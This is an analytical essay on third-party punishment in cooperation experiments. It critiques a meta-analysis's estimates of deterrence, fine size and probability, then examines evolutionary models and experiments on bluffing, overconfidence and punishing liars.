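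For a yes-or-no choice, an effect of *g* multiplies the odds of cooperating by roughly *e*^(1.81*g*). The table uses this formula to show what each effect would mean in a game where 30% of players cooperate without a third party. It also shows what each effect would mean in the Milan dictator game, where an equal split was 5 tokens and the standard deviation was about 1.35 tokens.

| Effect (g) | Players who would cooperate | Average gift in the Milan game |
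|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.9 |
| 0.52 | 52% | 1.6 |
| 0.73 | 62% | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 65% | 2.0 |

If an effect doubled both figures, more than a third of players would still defect, and the average dictator would still give away far less than half.

Results also varied a good deal more than chance would produce. The variation that Shen and colleagues report within and between articles implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.58. If these effects follow a bell curve, adding a third party makes people less cooperative in roughly one case in ten.

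The average effect was 0.55 for reward, 0.89 for punishment combined with reward, and 0.80 for compensation, though the compensation average comes from only five estimates. These differences could be due to chance.

### Watching and punishing

Shen and colleagues found an average effect of 0.78 when the comparison was with no third party and 0.64 when it was with a third party who could only watch. Taken at face value, the difference of 0.14 means that being watched accounts for a little under a fifth of the effect. The plausible range for that difference is −0.12 to 0.40, so watching could explain anywhere from none of the effect to about half of it.

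The two averages come largely from different experiments, with different games and players. A 2024 thesis by Xiao Zhen allows a closer comparison, because each of its three experiments with children had all three versions of the dictator game, with about 60 children in each. In Shen and colleagues' published data table, the threat of punishment had an average effect of 1.11 compared with no third party and 1.08 compared with an observer, so nearly all of the effect on these children came from the power to punish.

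### Signs of missing results

Results from small experiments vary widely around the true effect, so some should show little or no effect. If researchers don't publish those results, the small experiments that are published will show larger effects than the big ones. Shen and colleagues found this pattern, and it was too strong to be explained by chance. The two largest effects in their data, 4.98 and 3.26, each came from comparing 12 people with 12 others.

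A method called trim and fill adds hypothetical results until small experiments are spread evenly around the average. Here it added 30 results and lowered the average effect to 0.52 (0.38 to 0.66). With 12 outliers removed first, the corrected figure was 0.55.

Shen and colleagues conclude that publication bias has little influence on their findings. That is fair as to whether third parties have any effect, but correcting for the bias reduces the estimated effect by more than a quarter. They did not correct the figure for punishment alone, which would fall from 0.80 to about 0.57 if it shrank by the same proportion.

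The corrected estimate may not be right either, because small experiments can show larger effects for other reasons. For example, Shen and colleagues entered an effect of 1.52 for Hou's experiment in China. That figure looks large partly because it compares group averages, while the figures for Meran compare individual children. Shen and colleagues also counted 40 people in each of Hou's conditions, although they formed only ten groups, which makes the result look more precise than it is.

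### Who did the punishing

The average for punishment includes many estimates that don't measure third-party punishment in the sense used here. The data table lists 81 estimates for punishment alone, one fewer than the published analysis. Fewer than half involve a person who gave up money to punish, and in 15 the sanction was social, such as criticism or gossip, rather than a fine.

| Punisher | Articles | Estimates | Median effect |
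|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 9 | 28 | 1.03 |
| Person who paid nothing | 6 | 15 | 0.93 |
| Person who paid | 12 | 37 | 0.71 |
| Person who paid, leaving out Chen Sijing's dissertation | 11 | 27 | 0.44 |

(One further estimate, of −0.86, has no information on cost.)

Chen Sijing's 2011 dissertation at Zhejiang University has a large influence on the pooled result because it supplies ten of the 37 estimates, all of them above the median. Its influence is smaller when each article counts once. The median of the 12 article averages is 0.62, and it hardly changes when the dissertation is excluded.

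Shen and colleagues compared human and computer third parties across all types of intervention and found average effects of 0.67 for humans and 0.92 for computers, a difference that could be due to chance. Third parties who paid to intervene did not differ clearly from those who didn't. A computer that never misses an offence may deter better than a person, but a person's decision may convey more disapproval, so these advantages could partly cancel out. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the punisher from that of the game, because computers were used mostly in public goods games, while humans often punished players in dictator games.

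Across the 14 estimates outside Chen's dissertation, the median effect on adult dictators facing a person who pays to punish is about 0.4. The best recent evidence shows smaller effects. Windrich and colleagues compared three groups of 73 to 87 dictators with 189 who faced no third party, and found effects of 0.04, 0.13 and 0.23. Xiao Zhen found that children responded more.

Some entries in the data table look wrong:

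- Brañas-Garza and Ottone's dictators in Milan faced a third party who could punish, but the table puts the experiment under reward. It also gives positive effects for both sexes, although one sex gave slightly less when a third party was present.
- The third parties in the Austrian kindergartens gave up tokens to punish, but the table has them paying nothing.
- One estimate of 1.01 for punishment with reward appears twice, under two different articles.
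- Four estimates come from Chen and colleagues' work on spillovers, described earlier. They measure how people behaved after hearing of a punishment or seeing one, when they faced no threat themselves.

None of these would change an average of 130 estimates much. They matter more for the analyses of intensity and probability, which use fewer estimates and depend on a few unusual ones.

### The size of the fine

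Instead of comparing the fine with the offender's gain, Shen and colleagues used this ratio:

intensity = smallest possible fine ÷ most that an offender can earn by breaking the rule.

The intensity measure depends more on which fines were available than on how large a fine anyone expected. In the Zurich dictator game, the smallest fine was 3 points and a dictator could keep 100, so the intensity is 0.03, whether third parties typically took 3 points or 150. In the standard public goods game, a lone free rider earns 44 points, so a single deduction point has an intensity of 0.07, although he gains only 12 of those points by free riding. The experiment in Meran scores 1 because the only fine available took everything a defector had earned.

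Across 97 estimates, Shen and colleagues found that the effect rose by 0.28 for each unit of intensity (*p* = 0.042). Their regression line is

effect = 0.68 + 0.28 × intensity.

It predicts an effect of 0.71 at an intensity of 0.1 and 0.96 at an intensity of 1. In a game where 30% cooperate without a third party, about 60% would cooperate if the smallest fine were close to nothing, and 71% if it took everything. On this reading, having a sanction at all matters far more than its size. That would fit the idea that punishment works as a signal, but a third party can still impose a large fine when the minimum is tiny.

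The slope also depends on very little data. Four of the intensities are 3 and account for about two-thirds of the variation in intensity, while the rest are between 0.01 and 1. The four come from a 2019 thesis by Zhang Ziying at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University. Its punishment experiment matches the one with 160 students described earlier, in which a computer fined low contributors one or three times their shortfall. The intensities of 1 and 3 seem to be those multiples, but under the coding rule they should be much lower. Even a player who gave nothing while the other three gave everything would have been fined 15 or 45 tokens out of earnings of 44, an intensity of 0.34 or 1.02.

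A straight line fitted to all 97 estimates with equal weight has the same slope as the published one, 0.28. Without the four estimates at 3, the slope falls to 0.20, with a plausible range from about −0.3 to 0.7. The pooled data therefore can't establish how much the size of a fine matters.

Comparisons within a single article are more persuasive, because the game and the players stay the same. In Chen and colleagues' public goods game, the effect was 0.44 with a possible fine of 1 token and 0.83 with a fine of 10. The effect also rose with the fine in Windrich's experiment, although all three effects were small. In Zhang's thesis, tripling the fine raised the effect from 1.97 to 2.90 when fines were certain and from 1.34 to 1.72 when they were random. In every such comparison in the data, the larger fine had the larger effect, so larger fines probably work better.

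### The probability of a fine

Shen and colleagues used "probability" to mean either the chance that a third party would respond to a given act or the share of a group that third parties had sanctioned. These measures differ slightly, because someone who learns that 90% of a group paid a fine also learns how common the offence was.

Across 53 estimates, the effect on cooperation rose by about 0.01 for each percentage point increase in the probability of a sanction (*p* = 0.052), from 0.05 at zero probability. The predicted effect is about 0.15 when the probability is 10%, 0.55 when it is 50% and 1.05 when a sanction is certain. If 30% of people cooperated at the outset, these effects would raise cooperation to 36%, 54% and 74%, respectively. This relationship is much steeper than the one for intensity.

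In the preprint's abstract, Shen and colleagues write that intensity and probability both significantly influence the effect, but in the text they call probability only "marginally significant". They dropped the word "significantly" from the published abstract but still contrast the two with eight other factors that had no significant effect. Only intensity, with a p-value of 0.042, meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Probability's p-value of 0.052 is almost equally strong evidence, and neither result is strong when researchers test ten factors. If none of the ten mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one meeting the threshold.

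A larger problem is where the probabilities come from. The data table lists 55, and 39 of them are 100%. Of the 16 lower ones, ten are from Chen Sijing's dissertation, in which participants played a dictator game:

| Probability of punishment | Effect compared with an observer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.93 |
| 50% (two estimates) | 0.95 and 1.21 |
| 60% | 1.70 |
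| 70% | 2.08 |
| 80% | 2.16 |
| 90% | 2.26 |

These effects rise by about 0.02 per percentage point, twice as fast as the pooled line. The three largest are among the 12 outliers that Shen and colleagues identified, assuming that their numbering follows the order of the data table. They kept the outliers because removing any single estimate hardly changed the overall average. That check doesn't test whether the slope for probability would remain without the outliers.

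The remaining evidence is thin. Outside Chen's dissertation, the six estimates with a probability below 100% average 0.42, and the 39 in which sanctions were certain average 0.93. The difference is in the same direction, but the six come from only three articles. Two of them are Xiao and Houser's, whose fine was too small to deter a selfish player at any probability. Only one other article, by Liu Xu and colleagues in 2010, varied probability substantially within the same design. In that article, fines that were certain worked slightly worse than fines with a 33% chance (0.71 against 1.00), while social sanctions that were certain worked slightly better than those with a 30% chance (0.95 against 0.74).

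Experiments designed to study the probability of punishment contributed little to the pooled analysis of probability. Shen and colleagues entered Qin and Wang's comparison of three probabilities as a single estimate of 1.44, with no probability attached. They also recorded no probability for the random fines in Zhang's thesis. They acknowledge that they had too few low and moderate probabilities to test whether the effect peaks in the middle, as Qin and Wang's results suggest. They also analysed intensity and probability separately, although deterrence depends on their product.

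At a 10% probability of punishment, the pooled line predicts an effect of 0.15, but Chen found 0.76, so the line fits poorly even where its main source has data. No estimate covers probabilities below 10%, and the chance that a passer-by will punish a minor offence against a stranger is probably a few per cent.

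## Exaggeration and overconfidence

People can take more than their share by appearing stronger or more skilled than they are. They are bluffing, or exaggerating, if they knowingly make others overrate them, and overconfident if they overrate themselves. The claim that third-party punishment can restrain exaggeration and overconfidence rests mainly on a 2016 evolutionary model in which players compete for a resource. That model developed from earlier attempts to explain why overconfidence is so common.

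### Why overclaiming can pay

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009), by Dominic Johnson and James Fowler, describes a contest between two individuals for a resource worth *r*. Each claims it if she believes she is the stronger. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. Someone who makes no claim neither gains nor loses anything.

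Suppose a player thinks her rival will claim with probability *q*, and that she would win a fight with probability *w*. On average, claiming earns her

(1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × (*w* × *r* − *c*).

If the resource is worth 2.5, fighting lowers a player's payoff by 1, her rival claims half the time and she would win only 30% of fights, claiming earns her 1.125 on average. She should therefore claim even though she is probably weaker. An accurate player who claims only when she thinks she is stronger would stay out and earn nothing, while an overconfident one would claim. If the rival always claimed, the same player would lose 0.25 on average by claiming, so overconfidence helps only if rivals sometimes don't claim.

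Whether overconfidence spreads also depends on uncertainty about rivals' strength. If everyone could see exactly how strong everyone else was, a weak player's overconfidence would only lead her into fights that she lost. In Johnson and Fowler's model, players misjudge their rivals, and overconfidence spreads if the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from a fight. In different versions of the model, the resource has to be worth more than 1.5 or about 0.7 times that harm. The Hawk–Dove game, in which some players always fight for a resource and others always give way, is a special case of the model. Nobody bluffs in the model, so overconfidence can spread even if it doesn't help anyone deceive others.

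The result depends on the rule for claiming. A player who judged her own strength correctly but claimed whenever the average return was positive would do at least as well as an overconfident one. The model therefore explains the advantage of bold claiming better than it explains why people hold false beliefs about themselves.

### How a false claim differs from free riding

A free rider in the standard public goods game always makes his group poorer. A false claim can have three different effects on the combined earnings of the two players, using the same numbers as before:

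- If it scares off a stronger rival, the resource changes hands but combined earnings stay at 2.5.
- If it starts a fight, combined earnings fall from 2.5 to 0.5, because each player loses 1.
- If neither player would otherwise have claimed the resource, combined earnings rise from 0 to 2.5.

Free riding is also visible once the experimenter reveals everyone's contributions, but a successful bluff leaves no evidence, because the rival backs down and nobody tests the bluffer's strength. An overconfident person doesn't know that he is claiming too much, so the threat of a fine can deter him only if it makes him doubt himself.

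*Absolute Versus Relative Success* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2021) found that overclaiming can still leave everyone worse off. The study had 298 participants in France, mostly students. Pairs earned a joint prize by answering quiz questions, then had to agree on who would get 70% of it and who 30%. Before bargaining, each person received a signal about which of them had done better, which was correct 75% of the time. The signal's errors made some people more confident than others even though they hadn't performed better, so the researchers could test the effect of confidence itself.

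If both partners claimed the larger share, they had three minutes to argue by text message. The prize then shrank steadily to zero over the next 30 seconds. More confident people got a larger share than their partners, but confidence reduced the amount they received overall. Partners who had both received good news about their performance earned less on average than partners who had both received bad news.

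### Bluffing without punishment

In *Bluffing promotes overconfidence on social networks*, Li, Cong and colleagues (2014) added bluffing to the contest. Players on a square grid compete with their four nearest neighbours and copy the overconfidence of those who earn more. Each player has a fixed low, middle or high ability and either always or never bluffs.

Overconfidence spread further when some players bluffed, because it helped players stand up to rivals who were weaker than they looked. In one set of simulations, where the resource was worth three times the cost of a fight, the share of overconfident players rose from 10% to 42.5%, or from 30% to 62.6%. Bluffing helped weak players most, and raised strong players' earnings by a third at most. Weak bluffers earned between 1.03 and 8.62 times as much as weak players who did not bluff, depending on how common bluffing and overconfidence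 were at the start.

Overconfidence fell sharply once the value of the resource (*r*) was more than twice the cost of a fight (*c*). Li and colleagues attribute this to everyone claiming more often, which leads to more fights that reveal who is really strong. The threshold is probably exactly twice the cost because two equally strong players who fight share the resource and earn *r*/2 − *c* each, so in the model they fight only if *r* is more than twice *c*. In an extended version where players could also copy bluffing, the drop disappeared and overconfidence kept rising with the value of the resource.

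### The resource competition model

The 2016 model lets both traits evolve from the start and adds punishment. In *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) set it up as follows:

1. Player *i* has a true ability *γᵢ*, which never changes, an overconfidence *αᵢ* and a bluffing level *βᵢ*. All three start at random values, usually between 0 and 1.
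2. She believes that her ability is *kᵢ* = *γᵢ* + *αᵢ*, but others see an ability of *mᵢ* = *γᵢ* + *βᵢ*.
3. When she meets player *j*, she claims the resource if *kᵢ* > *mⱼ* − *δ*. The number *δ*, called the system bias, is the same for everyone. A positive *δ* makes all players bolder, so more encounters end in a fight.
4. A lone claimant earns *r*. If both claim, the one with the higher true ability earns *r* − *c* and the other earns −*c*. A player who doesn't claim earns 0.
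5. A randomly chosen player adds up her earnings from all her neighbours and compares them with those of one neighbour. If she lost a fight with that neighbour, then with probability *p* she is punished, which means that her overconfidence and bluffing both drop to the lowest levels found anywhere in the population.
6. Otherwise she may copy the neighbour's overconfidence, his bluffing or both. The chance of copying each one rises with the neighbour's lead in earnings, by the same formula as in Wen and colleagues' simulation.

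Suppose a weaker player has a true ability of 0.4, an overconfidence of 0.3 and a bluffing level of 0.5. She thinks her ability is 0.7 and displays 0.9. A stronger player has a true ability of 0.6, an overconfidence of 0.1 and a bluffing level of 0.2. He also thinks his ability is 0.7, but displays 0.8. The resource is worth 2.5, and fighting reduces a player's payoff by 1.

| System bias (*δ*) | The weaker player claims if | The stronger player claims if | Weaker player earns | Stronger player earns |
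|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 > 0.8 (no) | 0.7 > 0.9 (no) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 > 0.65 (yes) | 0.7 > 0.75 (no) | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 > 0.5 (yes) | 0.7 > 0.6 (yes) | −1 | 1.5 |

With no system bias, each player believes the other's bluff and the resource goes to waste. With a bias of 0.15, the weaker player takes it without a fight. The players fight and reveal their true abilities only when the bias is 0.3, so the weaker player can be punished only in that case. If she is punished, and some players in the population have overconfidence and bluffing values close to 0, her own values fall to about 0. At the next meeting she would claim the resource only if 0.4 were greater than 0.5, so she stays out and the stronger player takes it.

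The winner stays overconfident and keeps bluffing. He would do so even if he had exaggerated far more than the loser, because players in the model are punished for losing fights, not for how much they exaggerate.

### What happened to bluffing and overconfidence

Without punishment or system bias, bluffing and overconfidence both settled at high levels. Players who bluffed little disappeared first. Once nearly everyone left was bluffing heavily, the more overconfident players did better, and eventually the whole population had the same levels of both traits.

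When punishment was certain and the system bias was 1, overconfidence almost vanished. Nearly half the players were punished early on, and most of the population then had low levels of both overconfidence and bluffing. Later the population moved towards a shifting balance between players low in both traits and players who combined moderate overconfidence with heavy bluffing.

Bluffing always ended up more common than overconfidence. Raising the probability of punishment reduced both traits only slightly, while raising the system bias reduced them substantially. A negative system bias, which makes players too cautious to fight, quickly drove both traits to their maximum.

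Li and colleagues also raised the maximum overconfidence a player could have. With a 30% chance of punishment, average overconfidence fell drastically as a fraction of that maximum, but bluffing hardly fell. Part of the fall in overconfidence comes from dividing by a larger maximum. If average overconfidence stayed at 0.4 while the maximum rose from 1 to 2, the fraction would halve without anyone becoming less overconfident.

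### How much of this is due to punishment

The rule for claiming explains many of these results. Rearranged, it says that player *i* claims when

*γᵢ* − *γⱼ* > *βⱼ* − *αᵢ* − *δ*.

Overconfidence and system bias affect a player's readiness to fight in the same way. A player with an overconfidence of 0 and a system bias of 1 is as ready to fight as one with an overconfidence of 1 and no system bias. A rise in system bias (*δ*) therefore makes every player readier to fight, so players need less overconfidence of their own.

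When *δ* is 1, the stronger player always claims, because no bluff can be large enough to scare him off. Overconfidence can then only lead a weaker player into fights that she loses, so players who copy successful neighbours should become less overconfident even if nobody is punished. Overconfidence nearly disappears when *p* and *δ* are both 1, but this is therefore weak evidence that punishment works. A better test would compare the level of overconfidence in that case with the level at the same *δ* without punishment. Li and colleagues found that changing *p* has only a slight effect, which suggests that this difference is small.

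Bluffing survives better than overconfidence because it never reduces a player's earnings. It affects only whether her rival claims, and she is never worse off when he stays out. It also protects her from punishment, since a rival who stays out can't beat her in a fight. Overconfidence exposes her to punishment by leading her into fights she may lose. In this model, overconfident players therefore suffer most from punishment, while the best bluffers avoid some of it.

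The rule also explains why the system bias matters more than the probability of punishment. Suppose that everyone has the same overconfidence and the same bluffing level, that these two are equal, and that abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The stronger player then always claims, and the weaker one claims only if the gap in ability is less than *δ*. With a resource worth 2.5 and fights that cost 1, this gives:

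| System bias (*δ*) | Encounters that end in a fight | Chance that a given player loses a fight | Average combined earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 38% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

In the top row nobody loses a fight, so nobody is punished even if *p* is 1. In a real simulation players differ, so a few fights happen even without system bias, but the probability of punishment still matters only after a fight.

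The last column shows the losses from exposing exaggeration. In the top row, exaggeration does no harm because each player's overconfidence exactly cancels the other's bluffing, so the stronger player takes the resource unopposed, as if both were honest. Fights expose weak players, but they also destroy most of the resource.

Making everyone honest could reduce combined earnings. When *δ* is 1 and all players bluff as much as possible without being overconfident, weaker players stay out and combined earnings are 2.5. If punishment removed all bluffing, every encounter would end in a fight and combined earnings would fall to 0.5. Restraining exaggeration helps in this model only if it prevents fights or stops resources from going unclaimed.

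### Neighbours and true ability

The number of neighbours mattered more than how they were arranged. A square grid and a random network gave similar results when every player had four neighbours. With 8 or 16, bluffing rose and overconfidence fell slightly. When punishment was certain and the system bias was 1, bluffing dropped steeply as the resource became more valuable, but only when players had four neighbours.

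Li and colleagues also tried a network in which a few players have very many neighbours and most have few, as on social media. Bluffing was clearly higher than when everyone had four neighbours, even though the average number was the same. Overconfidence was lower, but only when the system bias was large.

Strong players, those with a true ability above 0.5, ended up more overconfident than average and bluffed more. They often took the resource unopposed and usually won when they had to fight, so they were seldom punished. Punished players had lower true ability on average and earned less than the others, although both gaps narrowed as the number of neighbours grew.

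This is an awkward result for anyone who hopes that sanctions will restrain the powerful. The punishment mostly reaches people who were already losing.

### Whether this is third-party punishment

Li and colleagues use the phrase "third-party punishment", but they also write of centralized sanctions, which describes their model better. Only the two competitors are present at a fight in the model. No bystander watches, decides whether to punish or gives anything up to do so.

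The loser doesn't pay a fine either. She has lost *c*, but so has the winner, and she would have lost it without punishment. Punishment changes only her overconfidence and bluffing, which often saves her money because she gets into fewer hopeless fights. In public goods games, by contrast, even the automatic fines made offenders poorer.

The punishment can't deter anyone, because players copy successful neighbours without thinking about what might happen to them. The condition that an expected fine must exceed the gain from an offence therefore doesn't apply. The size of the punishment also doesn't vary with the offence, since slight and extreme exaggerators both drop to the lowest level in the population.

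More seriously, the model assumes the effect it is supposed to demonstrate. Its rule makes every punished player stop exaggerating, so exaggeration has to fall among those players. The simulation therefore cannot settle the interesting question of whether real people who are caught and fined become more modest. It can show whether such a change would last once players start copying successful exaggerators again, and the change lasts much better for overconfidence than for bluffing.

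A more natural reading is that the model describes humiliation or learning. A boxer who talks himself into a fight with a much better one may come out humbler, even if no spectator punishes him. To model third-party punishment, it would need onlookers who give up some of their own payoff to reduce that of exposed bluffers, and their willingness to do so would have to evolve too. Those onlookers would face the same second-order free-rider problem as any other punisher.

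### Whether bystanders pay to punish liars

People pay to punish dishonesty that has not harmed them. In *Dishonesty invites costly third-party punishment* (Ohtsubo, Masuda and colleagues, 2010), bystanders saw a game in which one player, the trustee, promised to return a certain amount if another player handed over his money, but then returned less.

In the first experiment, the trustee promised half and returned less. Bystanders were willing to pay more to punish him than to punish a trustee who had shared just as unfairly without promising anything. Because he was both dishonest and unfair, a second experiment tested dishonesty alone. The trustee promised more than half and returned exactly half, so he had lied but the outcome was fair. Of 30 participants, 16 punished him, while only 1 of 30 punished a trustee who returned half without making a false promise.

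With 30 participants, the true punishment rate for the liar could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%. Even the low end is far above the rate for the honest trustee, and unequal earnings cannot explain the difference because the money was divided equally in both cases. Dishonesty alone therefore provokes costly punishment, at least in a laboratory. However, the trustee lied about what he would do, not about his ability.

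### Whether sanctions reduce lying

The most direct test of exaggeration is Dimant and Gesche's *Nudging enforcers* (2023). They recruited 170 people online and put them into pairs with a chance to win a bonus of 2.50 dollars. One member of each pair always had three lottery tickets. The other rolled a virtual five-sided die and received as many tickets as the number he reported, so he could improve his chances by exaggerating.

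After reporting his roll, a participant learned that a third participant would see both the roll and the report and could fine him up to 1.50 dollars for reporting too high a number. He could then change his report. The first reports were about 29% too high on average. The revised ones were 0.44 lower but still 0.46 above the true rolls, so the threat of a fine removed roughly half of the exaggeration.

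In a separate experiment, 1,240 Americans set the fines. On average, they imposed about 45% of the maximum fine for exaggerating by 1, and about ten percentage points more for each further step. The table compares these fines with a reporter's expected gain from the most profitable lie of each size.

| Rolled | Reported | Chance of winning if honest | Chance of winning after lying | Expected gain from lying | Average fine |
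|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 40% | $0.38 | $0.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 50% | $0.63 | $0.82 |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 57% | $0.80 | $0.97 |
| 1 | 5 | 25% | 63% | $0.94 | $1.12 |

Even the most tempting lies cost reporters more in fines than they brought in, so reporters who correctly expected the fines and cared only about money would have stopped exaggerating. Those who continued may have underestimated the fines, since they had no way of learning how people would punish them.

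The fines may not explain all of the fall in exaggeration. Everyone faced the threat of a fine when reporting a second time, and some people might have corrected themselves without it. Reporters also learned for the first time that another participant would see their lie, and shame could have had the same effect as a fine. Fines were probably larger and more common because bystanders didn't have to pay to impose them.

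The people who set the fines were also more lenient towards exaggerators who started at a disadvantage. They imposed about 44% of the maximum fine on lies that made the two players' chances more equal, compared with 53% on lies of similar size that gave the liar an unfair advantage. In the evolutionary model, by contrast, weak players are punished most.

Other experiments compare games with and without punishment. In *Punishing liars*, Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2018) had one player recommend an option to another, who did not know what each option paid. In some conditions, the player who received the advice could punish a lie severely and at no cost. Lies were also revealed afterwards in the game without punishment, so the observed effect came from punishment rather than exposure.

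Honest advice became much more common when punishment was possible. It was about as common when only half of the lies came to light as when all of them did, and it stayed high in most versions of the game even when only 10% did. But at 25%, people were significantly less honest than at 100%. There is no obvious reason why a 25% risk should deter less than a 10% one, so the dip may be due to chance. The punishers were the people who had been lied to, and victims usually punish more than bystanders.

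Behnk and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on punishing lies and found mixed results. In three of them, punishing wiped out the punisher's own earnings as well as the liar's, and the option to punish did not reduce lying overall. In a fourth, punishment was cheaper but milder, and it reduced bias in advice only if both sides knew from the start that the adviser had something to gain.

One experiment they reviewed, Xiao's 2013 study of profit-seeking punishment, does have a third party, who could halve a liar's earnings at no cost. When the punisher could not profit, lying fell compared with a game without punishment, but only if the player receiving the advice saw, before deciding what to do, whether the adviser had been fined. This fits the idea that a fine signals a norm, but lying may also have fallen because a receiver who sees the fine can ignore the bad advice, which leaves the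 liar with less to gain.

Two experiments thus suggest that people lie less when an uninvolved person can fine them. The punisher paid nothing in either experiment, and the lies were about a die roll or the value of an option. Nobody seems to have tested whether bystanders who have to pay to punish can make people exaggerate their own abilities less.

### What happens to overconfident people who are found out

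Fines are an odd remedy for overconfidence because overconfident people believe what they claim, so information may work better. In *Overconfidence as a social bias* (2014), people working alone on a simple task were not overconfident when they had money at stake and received feedback. When they could observe what others did, they became overconfident despite the money and feedback. Having other people around may therefore encourage overconfidence by itself.

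People can also gain from overconfidence. In *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, van der Weele and Schwardmann describe an experiment in which people became more confident in their own performance when they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. This confidence made them more persuasive. A sanction would have to outweigh this advantage, which it could do only if others discovered the truth.

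Even exposing overconfidence may not be enough to restrain it. Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore reported three studies in 2013 in which group members learned how good an overconfident colleague really was. The members did not react negatively and still viewed the colleague positively. In the evolutionary model, by contrast, a single exposed bluff can eliminate a player's exaggeration.

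Other studies find that people do lose credibility when their overconfidence is exposed. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that confident witnesses lost their advantage in credibility once people learned that their confidence was misplaced. In 2017, Colin Vullioud and colleagues compared advisers who gave the same wrong advice but with different degrees of confidence. People trusted the more confident adviser more at first, but lost more trust in him when the advice proved wrong. Vullioud and colleagues see confidence as a kind of commitment, which is persuasive because the speaker has more to lose if he is mistaken.

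In 2019, Tenney and colleagues suggested a way to reconcile these findings. In their experiments, people who had expressed overconfidence in words suffered more when their real performance came out than people who had shown it through posture or tone of voice. Others can check a spoken claim, such as a prediction of finishing first, against the result, but someone who only looked confident can deny having claimed anything.

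The observers in these studies were mostly choosing whom to believe, admire or work with. Turning away from an exposed braggart protects them from his mistakes and requires no sacrifice, unlike the choice of a bystander who pays to punish. Second-order free riding is also much less of a problem, because anyone who keeps trusting him bears the risk herself.
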